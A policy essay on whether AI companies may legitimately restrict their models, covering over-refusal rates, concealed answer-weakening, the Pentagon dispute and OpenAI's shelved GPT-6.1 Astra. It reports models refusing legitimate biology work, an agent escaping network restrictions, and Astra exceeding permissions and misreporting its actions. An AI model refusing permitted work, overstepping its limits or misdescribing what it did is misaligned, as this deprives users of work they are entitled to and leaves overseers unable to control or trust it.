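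How the blocks are distributed also matters. The 5,000 blocks are a nuisance if they are spread across thousands of users, but if 100 biologists get all of them, each is blocked an average of 50 times and will probably stop using the model. Attackers may be more persistent than biologists. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

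Now suppose the developer makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of attacks but wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests. It stops 0.4 more attacks and blocks 45,000 more harmless requests, or about 112,500 for each extra attack stopped. Averaged over all the attacks it stops, the stricter filter blocks only about 5,050 harmless requests per attack. A board deciding whether to approve the change should ask for the first figure, because the average greatly understates how many harmless requests the added strictness blocks for each extra attack it stops.

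### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a harmless request. The 0.5% rate in the example is lower than some recent filters achieve. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a classifier that wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless requests on average across seven sets. It flagged none of the programming and mathematics problems, but it flagged about 3% to 6% of a set of everyday instructions, depending on which model it was built into. In the example, a rate of 1.5% would block 15,000 harmless requests, and 6% would block 60,000.

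Biologists have a much harder time. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. Each group of three requests asked for the same kind of help with different proteins: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous germ, and one from the most tightly controlled germs and toxins. The models' refusal rates on identical requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

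The model that refused most often was not the best at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. The researchers measured this ability by taking the share of dangerous requests each model refused and subtracting the share of harmless requests it refused. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting any better at detecting dangerous requests. The filter in the worked example would score 0.945.

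These scores depend on what counts as dangerous. The test sorts requests by the protein they mention, so a model gets credit for refusing someone who wants a molecule that binds to a toxin, even though that person may be trying to make an antidote.

*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a similar problem in a safety task. Researchers asked models to screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, respectively. Their scores on the measure above would be 0.20 and 0.53. Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model from the same company, refused none, so a laboratory that needed the screening could have used it instead.

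Weidener and colleagues mainly object that researchers now use language models to run a chain of other programs, so one refusal stops the whole chain. They cite another team's test in which three of six leading models refused every task. They aren't neutral, because they work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and ran into inconsistent refusals in their own work. But they acknowledge that nobody has settled whether cautious filters mainly prevent harm or obstruct research.

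Developers publish less useful figures. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't an error rate. Still, if the true figure were 5% and one session in 1,000 were malicious, at least 98% of the sessions that triggered the safeguards would be harmless. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic's Dianne Penn called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that they would divert some legitimate scientific and security work to a weaker model.

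The term "false positive" can also mislead. When Anthropic later described its work on Fable 5's biology filter, it defined a false positive as a block on content outside the topics the filter is meant to cover. By this definition, blocking a vaccine researcher who asks about a covered topic counts as correct, though she loses as much as if the filter had made a mistake. A regulator who asks only for the false-positive rate will therefore miss many of the people a filter hurts.

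Some users can get a filter changed. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked promptly with the agency to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A scientist without an agency's backing may have to file a bug report. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, filed one about Fable 5.

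Outsiders can't easily measure the loss. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a test of Fable 5 without its filters measures a model the public can't use, and a test with them may soon be out of date because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time. It would help if developers had independent specialists judge a random sample of blocked requests and published the share that looked legitimate.

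### Treating a threshold as crossed, to be safe

Developers sometimes add strict safeguards without knowing that a model needs them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called ASL-3, meant mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold that required them, but said it could not rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

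It is hard to tell before release whether a model would help a novice work with pathogens. A model may pass every written test on the subject and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory, and a realistic trial with novices takes months. A company that waited for proof before restricting a model would have to either delay it for everyone or release it without safeguards.

The filter blocks harmless requests whether or not the model is dangerous, but it prevents serious attacks only if the model is dangerous. If there is a one in five chance that it is, each potential attack must be five times as harmful for the filter to break even, so the $10,526 in the table becomes about $52,600. This makes no practical difference for a possible pandemic, but it could easily change whether the filter is worth using against ordinary fraud.

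If the filter turns out to have been unnecessary, the biologists who went without answers lose the most, and nobody compensates them. The developer loses some sales and the money it spent on the filter. If the developer takes no precautions and the model turns out to be dangerous, the victims lose the most. Either way, a private company has risked other people's interests. But the company can loosen a filter next month, whereas it cannot undo an attack. As with a short delay, it therefore needs less authority to take the precaution than to omit it, provided that it keeps checking whether the precaution is necessary.

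The company has little incentive to check whether its filter is needed. An absence of attacks doesn't show whether the filter worked or was never necessary. The company could finish the tests it lacked time for before the release and commit in advance to loosening the filter if they show no danger. It could also bear more of the cost by paying to verify researchers quickly and not charging users for requests it blocks.

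### The limit that users could not see

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, it passed risky requests about biology, chemistry and hacking to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed out another restriction in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks. Anthropic said there that it would limit Fable 5's help with building frontier language models by weakening its answers without telling the user.

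Anthropic could do this by rewriting the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, or using a lightly retrained version. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In the system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might not have equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it said enforcing the ban this way would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

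Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the practice "shockingly hostile". Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought it violated a basic expectation that a tool will either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. By 11 June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) noted that an earlier version had described the initial safeguards. The company said it would send these requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as it did for biology. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* notes that Anthropic kept the restriction and changed only whether users could see it.

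A rare restriction can cost more than a common one if it is concealed. A concealed restriction that affects 0.03% of requests would affect 300 in a million, far fewer than the 5,000 harmless requests blocked in the worked example. But someone who gets an open refusal can try another model within a minute, while someone who unknowingly gets bad advice about training a model may spend a week testing it. If half of those 300 requests came from people who had done nothing wrong, and each lost a week worth $2,000, the total loss would be $300,000, compared with $100,000 for the 5,000 open refusals at $20 each.

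Weakened answers could also affect people who never received one. Tech Defused points out that a researcher with a bad result could not tell whether her experiment had failed, her code had a bug or Anthropic had interfered. Everyone doing similar work had reason to doubt the model's answers, including the vast majority whose answers were unaltered.

Even if the restriction had been wise and accurate, concealing it would still have wronged users. People who don't know that a company has restricted them can't object, explain their purpose or go elsewhere. Concealment also weakens the claim that the company merely declined to supply something, because it supplied something worse than users thought they were getting, like a shop that sells watered-down paint in the usual tin.

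There is a case for some secrecy. An attacker who sees an open refusal knows he has hit a filter and can reword his request until it gets through. Banks similarly don't tell suspected fraudsters how they were detected. Anthropic had also published the general policy, which is how its critics found out, but users couldn't tell from the policy whether it had affected them. Anthropic was willing to notify people who asked about weapons and hacking, where alerting an attacker could do the most damage. It is hard to see why requests that might help a competitor needed more secrecy than those.

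That choice also made the company's motives look worse. *Behold Mythos!* objects to the restriction even when it is applied openly, comparing it to Microsoft banning people from using Windows to write competing programs. Anthropic may sincerely fear a race with less careful companies, but it would benefit commercially from the rule even if it didn't. Now that the limit is open, a developer who dislikes it can at least use another company's model, and anyone can count what it blocks.

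### A limit on an elected government

The objection that nobody elected the company is strongest when the company restricts an elected government's use of its AI. On 27 February 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He was objecting to a restriction on the same grounds that critics usually use to object to releases.

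The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out how the dispute developed. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

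The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, and Congress can change the laws that govern surveillance, but neither can remove Amodei. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in a related case, says a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, asking in November who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". If the firms that build its weapons can't use Claude for that work, the limits affect far more than the department's own offices.

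Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It defended one limit by saying that Claude could not yet choose and attack targets reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It defended the other by saying that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The argument about reliability is much easier to accept from a private company, because Anthropic trained the model and knows how it fails. An aircraft maker may similarly refuse to approve a helicopter for weather in which it tends to crash. The army might still take the risk, but it would be unwise to ignore the warning.

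The argument about surveillance is political. If the law has failed to keep up with AI, Congress should fix it, and a company allowed to fill this gap could claim the right to fill others. Anthropic also made a political judgement in drawing the line, since its agreement with the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and protected only Americans from mass surveillance. On the other hand, a use may be lawful only because nobody has yet considered whether to forbid it. An election gives a government the right to make many decisions, but voting in one does not mean agreeing to every use of a technology that the law does not yet forbid.

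Anthropic did not need authority over the government if it was only declining to sell, and the facts mostly suggest that it was. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. This answers much, though perhaps not all, of the complaint about dependence. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so replacing it was evidently not immediate.

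One part of the government's account describes what would be a real veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. A general can plan around a fixed rule, but someone who must ask permission during an operation depends on what the company decides at that moment. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies, and it noted that Michael was describing an offer to make exceptions. But a company that wants to set limits without commanding anyone would do better to offer no exceptions than to grant them by phone during an operation.

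### What the courts have decided

The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* traces the appeals court case.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Temporarily blocks the government's measures | |
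| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic | |
| 25 September | | Rules for the department, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | | The government opposes a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin applied a statute about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had deployed it, and that the two limits existed only in the contract. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. But she said that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

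The other statute is broader. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court majority that its application depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. But Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would also train it to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and permitted by contract. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its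 systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction matters for legitimacy, whatever the statute means. The department could read the two limits, argue about them for months and take its business elsewhere. But it might learn of a refusal trained into the model only when a soldier needed an answer. The Fable 5 episode came three months after the designation, so it can't have caused the department's fear, but it showed that Anthropic was able and briefly willing to weaken a model's answers in secret. Judge Lin noted that the department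 tests each new model before using it. Those tests should catch most hidden limits, though probably not one that affects only rare requests.

In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority has turned "a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government answered that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision.

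Neither ruling forces Anthropic to sell Claude without its limits. If the government needed a model that only one company could supply, that company's refusal would matter much more. Congress could then pass a law compelling the company to supply it, on terms like those of a compulsory patent licence. The company could argue against the law in public and in court, but its claim to decide for everyone else would be very weak once an elected legislature had considered and decided the question.

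## Testing the reasons, the motives and the procedure

Anthropic does want Congress to pass an AI law, but not one that would require the company to sell anything. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal limit on how quickly companies may use their models to build better ones (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, replied that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from his verdict on the plan. Skynet is the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

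Le Pogam's complaint is a charge of regulatory capture, which happens when a company gets rules that protect it from competitors. Amodei had acknowledged in September that arguing for regulation gets Anthropic accused of this. People suspect other selfish motives. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is memorable advertising, and a company without enough computers to serve a new model to everyone might prefer to say it is holding the model back for safety.

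A selfish motive does not make a restriction wrong. If the driver who blocks a damaged bridge owns the ferry, the bridge may still be unsafe. But his only justification for closing the road was that he was acting on everyone's behalf until the police came. Once the other drivers learn that he owns the ferry, they have good reason to want someone else to inspect the bridge.

### What would count as evidence

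An act can serve both the public and the company, and Amodei's strategy, which he calls the Race to the Top, relies on this. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts recruits and sometimes customers, and rivals copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. If the strategy works, Anthropic benefits from caution, so a critic who shows that it benefited has shown only that the strategy works as Amodei says it does. To show bad faith, the critic needs evidence that Anthropic would have been less cautious if caution had been worse for its business.

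The best evidence of a company's motives is something that a company worried about safety would do and a purely selfish one probably wouldn't. Suppose an observer thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely. If 90% of worried companies and 60% of selfish ones would publish an anxious essay, reading one should raise her estimate that the company is worried from 50% to only 60%. If 90% of worried companies but only 10% of selfish ones would give up a profitable product, seeing a company do so should raise her estimate to 90%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a company's statements are weaker evidence than its willingness to lose money.

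The first thing to look for is lost revenue. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive usage, and therefore revenue, and that frequent releases are "inherent" to staying at the frontier. Holding back a finished model should therefore cost the company a good deal. Delaying a model that it could not have sold for months costs less, at least at first, and a company loses even less if it keeps selling everything else.

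A company may also want to look cautious to the public and fast-growing to investors, so it helps to compare what it tells each of them. If the two accounts agree, both are easier to believe, particularly because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble. Finally, it matters whether an outsider could catch the company lying, because a company risks little by making a claim that nobody can check, even if the claim is true.

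The other suspicions need their own tests. If a company restricts a model because it has too few computers, we would expect it to widen access when it gets more, whether or not its safeguards have improved. Regulatory capture is a more likely motive if the proposed rule would burden rivals more than the company proposing it. But capture does not explain why a company would delay its own model, since the delay helps its rivals. A critic who accuses Anthropic of capture has to argue that the company lost less from the delay than it stood to gain from making the law more likely.

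### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October 2026. The company intended the model to handle complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release after internal tests.

In those tests the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, but worse at respecting limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and did not accurately tell users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI plans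 to find out what caused the problem and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra would have been an odd way to seek publicity, since newspapers were reporting the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference that its newest model was more deceptive than the last one. A simpler explanation is that customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did, even if it is more capable. OpenAI also had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before.

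The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI does when safety and profit conflict. The public also has little reason to be suspicious of it, because the company's interest matched its users' interest.

If OpenAI had lied about its reason, an outsider still could not have found out. Safety would have been a more flattering reason to give if the model had only performed poorly. Jain said that it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* points out that the Journal's report did not name the evaluations. OpenAI could publish both models' scores, and the tests themselves if that would not help people cheat on them. Anyone with access to GPT-6 Astra could then repeat the tests to check its scores, but an independent evaluator would have to check the other model's.

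(Some people may connect the decision with an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said that a different model was responsible, so the incident is not evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra was unsafe.)

### What Anthropic gave up in November

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make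 later models more capable, though safety work is exempt from this wait.

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long, though he said the company might lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He also said no safety incident had caused the training delay, and that the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That is a good use of the time, though the figure comes from Anthropic and does not show how serious the problems were.

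Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, give this some support. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of lost progress would equal about 12 weeks of progress at the earlier pace. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, which gives 8 to 18 weeks.

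But Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one model, so it did not lose six weeks of all its progress. Tech Trenches, a blog by a programmer who uses Anthropic's models, points out that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay may hurt Anthropic more in 2027, when the next model arrives late. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The delay therefore probably set Anthropic back somewhat against its rivals, but it did not take any product off the market before the share sale.

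It would help to know how Anthropic used the computing power meant for pretraining. It could have gone to safety research, or to serving paying customers, which would have made the delay much cheaper. Wang and Soni report that safety took up roughly 6% of Anthropic's research computing during one week in July, which the company gave as a sample. If Anthropic published the same figure for each week of the delay, outsiders could see whether safety research gained from it.

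Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is only weak evidence that investors didn't see it as bad news. An index company was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Investors had also known about the training delay for five weeks.

### What investors heard

Anthropic had disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company told investors it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. It warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

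Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. The complaint is accurate, but the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more credible, because Anthropic described it in a document where lying is dangerous. The blog's author accepts this and believes the delay was real. The stated reason, preventing theft of the model, doesn't show whether Anthropic was acting out of concern for the public. A stolen model could harm the public, but the model is also Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about money would protect it too. In November Amodei gave a second reason for the delay, to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. That is better evidence of concern for the public, if the time was used that way.

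The two accounts differ more on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that this is Anthropic's core business plan, that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it, and that it does not intend to slow down on its own. Five weeks later, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on the same process and called it dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. The positions are compatible, because Anthropic could want to keep people involved and want the limit to bind everyone. But an investor who read only the prospectus and a citizen who read only the essay would have very different ideas of how eager Anthropic is to slow down. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was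 asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

The evidence for capture is also mixed. In October the press obtained a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model under the bill, and only if there was an imminent danger that the model would kill or badly injure over 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. After the leak, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise that part. In his November essay Amodei said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. The draft bill looks more like the work of a company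 seeking protection than the essay does, since such a company would hardly ask for what the essay supports.

Le Pogam's complaint about smaller companies is also partly right. The law Amodei describes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not affect a start-up that makes videos. But it would burden a company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for testing and wait 60 to 90 days, just as a rival that had recently raised $81 billion would. The government could reduce the rival's advantage by paying for the tests, but the smaller company would still have to wait.

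### Who could catch a false claim

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date on a calendar. Anthropic alone also decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and Amodei's essay does not say that anyone else will check what the new model did during the wait.

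thezvi quotes Amodei's remark that nobody should rely on big technology firms regulating themselves "as a complete solution". Amodei was arguing for legislation, but the remark applies just as well to his own company's measures until Congress acts.

Amodei's partial remedy is to give independent evaluators inside each company much the same access as employees. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in this way. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its commitments, including during training, when outsiders normally see nothing. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*, a Bulgarian newspaper report on the September essay, reports that Amodei also wants them to be free to publish their main conclusions without company edits.

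METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so the idea has been tried. But thezvi says the companies have not given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot judge much of the evidence behind them.

For many commitments, a short public answer would be enough. METR could say whether Anthropic's internal plans had set pretraining for November, and whether anyone used a new model for forbidden research in its first 14 days. Neither answer would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. The company's true claims would then be much more credible, because making a false one would be risky.

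### A standard written for insurers

Even an honest company with good reasons may lack the right to make a decision. American health insurers have faced this problem for decades. *Limits to Health Care* (Daniels and Sabin 1997) calls it the "legitimacy problem for insurers". A private insurer cannot pay for every treatment, so it must refuse some, and patients who never chose its rules bear the consequences, which can include death.

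People disagree about what a fair insurer should pay for, so they can't settle the matter that way. Many think the sickest patients deserve some priority even if the same money would help more people elsewhere, but few can say how much. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what procedure a fair-minded patient could accept even if she thought its result was wrong. Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, compares this to accepting a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial while believing the defendant did it.

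Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions. Suppose that an insurer refuses to pay for a new cancer drug.

1. **Public reasons.** Anyone can find out why the insurer refused, for instance because no trial has shown that the drug extends life.
2. **Relevant reasons.** People looking for terms they could justify to each other would accept that the reason bears on the decision, even if they would weigh it differently. Weak evidence passes, but a wish to please shareholders does not.
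3. **Appeal and revision.** The patient can challenge the refusal, and the insurer can change it if, say, a new trial succeeds.
4. **Enforcement.** Some form of regulation, voluntary or public, makes sure that the insurer meets the other three.

Nyrup suggests that legislators could require private technology companies to have internal committees that follow these conditions. He has digital health in mind, but his reason applies more widely. A doctor can ask a patient which risks she prefers when the benefits and risks are both hers, but nobody can settle a choice between one person's access and another person's safety by asking only one of them.

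The parallel with AI is close but imperfect. An insurer's customers have paid for cover, so a refusal may deny them something they were owed, whereas most people who want a withheld model have no such claim. The American Prospect says Americans distrust their insurers because insurers "make money by rejecting your care". A developer usually loses money by refusing people, which also gives them less reason to suspect it of refusing too often. Both differences suggest that a developer owes people somewhat less than an insurer does, unless it controls access to something they seriously need.

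### Can a fair procedure replace a vote?

A company could meet all four conditions without letting the public decide anything. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, note that public participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy under the framework. They think elected officials should have the last word on policy where possible. Voters can remove these officials, who also have to weigh each policy against everything else a government does. An AI company has no duty to weigh safer software against cheaper medicine or better schools.

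In *Just Caring*, Leonard Fleck goes further and argues that the public must deliberate openly about the limits of health care. He has long criticised what he calls "invisible rationing", and rhetoric that blames government officials, but not private insurers, for rationing care. Something similar happened with AI in June, when most people who attacked the government's list of approved customers did not mention the list Anthropic had drawn up two months earlier.

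The conditions are also less precise than they look. *The ethical canary* warns that people disagree about what makes a procedure fair, and that critics find the idea of a "relevant" reason too vague. For example, a company could justify the same refusal by saying "This would help our competitors," which sounds relevant only to the company, or "This would help less careful developers," which sounds relevant to everybody. The second reason might be a polite version of the first.

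Still, there are too many decisions for a legislature to make them all, as Hutton Ferris and Kniess accept. They suggest keeping the biggest questions for parliaments and leaving the smallest to officials. For AI, Congress might decide whether anyone may sell a model that could help start a pandemic, but it could not sensibly decide which hospitals should get a hacking tool this week. Somebody else has to make the smaller decisions under rules Congress has set, and the four conditions are a good test of how they do it.

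Where Congress has set no rules, the conditions make a company's decisions easier to challenge and correct, but they cannot give the company the authority of a legislature. Being open to challenge and correction matters most if the company claims to be deciding only until someone with more right to decide takes over.

### Four restrictions scored

The table gives 2 points for meeting a condition, 1 for partly meeting it and 0 for not meeting it. The relevance scores cover only the reasons the company stated, so that it does not lose points twice for keeping other reasons private.

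| Restriction | Public reasons | Relevant reasons | Appeal and revision | Enforcement | Total out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Fable 5's concealed limits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The November training delay | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Glasswing gets 1 for public reasons because Anthropic explained why it restricted Mythos Preview but not how it chose among applicants. The reasons it gave, such as the number of people an attack could affect, are clearly relevant. Glasswing also gets 1 for appeal and revision because Anthropic said what would lead it to open up access, and it did widen membership, although rejected applicants had no formal way to object in the spring. Nobody outside Anthropic was responsible for making it meet the conditions.

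Anthropic published the policy on Fable 5's concealed limits but did not tell users when it was weakening their answers. Its fear of speeding up less careful developers was relevant, but its wish to enforce a ban on competing products was mainly its own concern. The score for appeal is 0 because users can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Anthropic reversed the concealment after two days of public anger, but that does not count as an appeal procedure. Telling users when the limit applies raises the first score to 2 and the total to 3.

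OpenAI gave a general reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but did not name the two evaluations, so it gets 1 for public reasons. Almost everyone would accept that a model exceeding its instructions is a relevant concern. OpenAI is investigating the fault and may use what it learns in later models, so it gets 1 for revision, but outsiders have no way to challenge the decision. No independent body has publicly confirmed the results.

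The November delay scores highest, although it has drawn harsher criticism than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic explained it publicly and gave reasons that anyone could recognise as relevant. Anthropic will review the delay in January, but only it can decide what counts as enough progress. The delay gets 1 for enforcement because securities law covers what Anthropic told investors. It cannot earn full marks because that law protects people who buy shares, not a hospital waiting for the next model. The 14-day wait, scored separately, would get 0 for enforcement unless evaluators check it.

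The score a restriction needs depends on how it affects people. OpenAI's score of 4 is good enough for GPT-6.1 Astra because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra or switch to a rival. The same score is poor for Glasswing because a bank that Anthropic turned away may face more attacks while its competitor faces fewer. No restriction scores more than 1 for enforcement, the hardest condition for a company to meet by itself. Anthropic has a trust with some power over the company, but thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

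### Would a release have to pass?

A company that releases a dangerous model puts at risk people who may never have heard of it, so it would be strange to hold a release to a lower standard than a restriction. Companies already tell the public more about releases. Anthropic published 319 pages on the abilities and risks of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while the public learned from a newspaper interview why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

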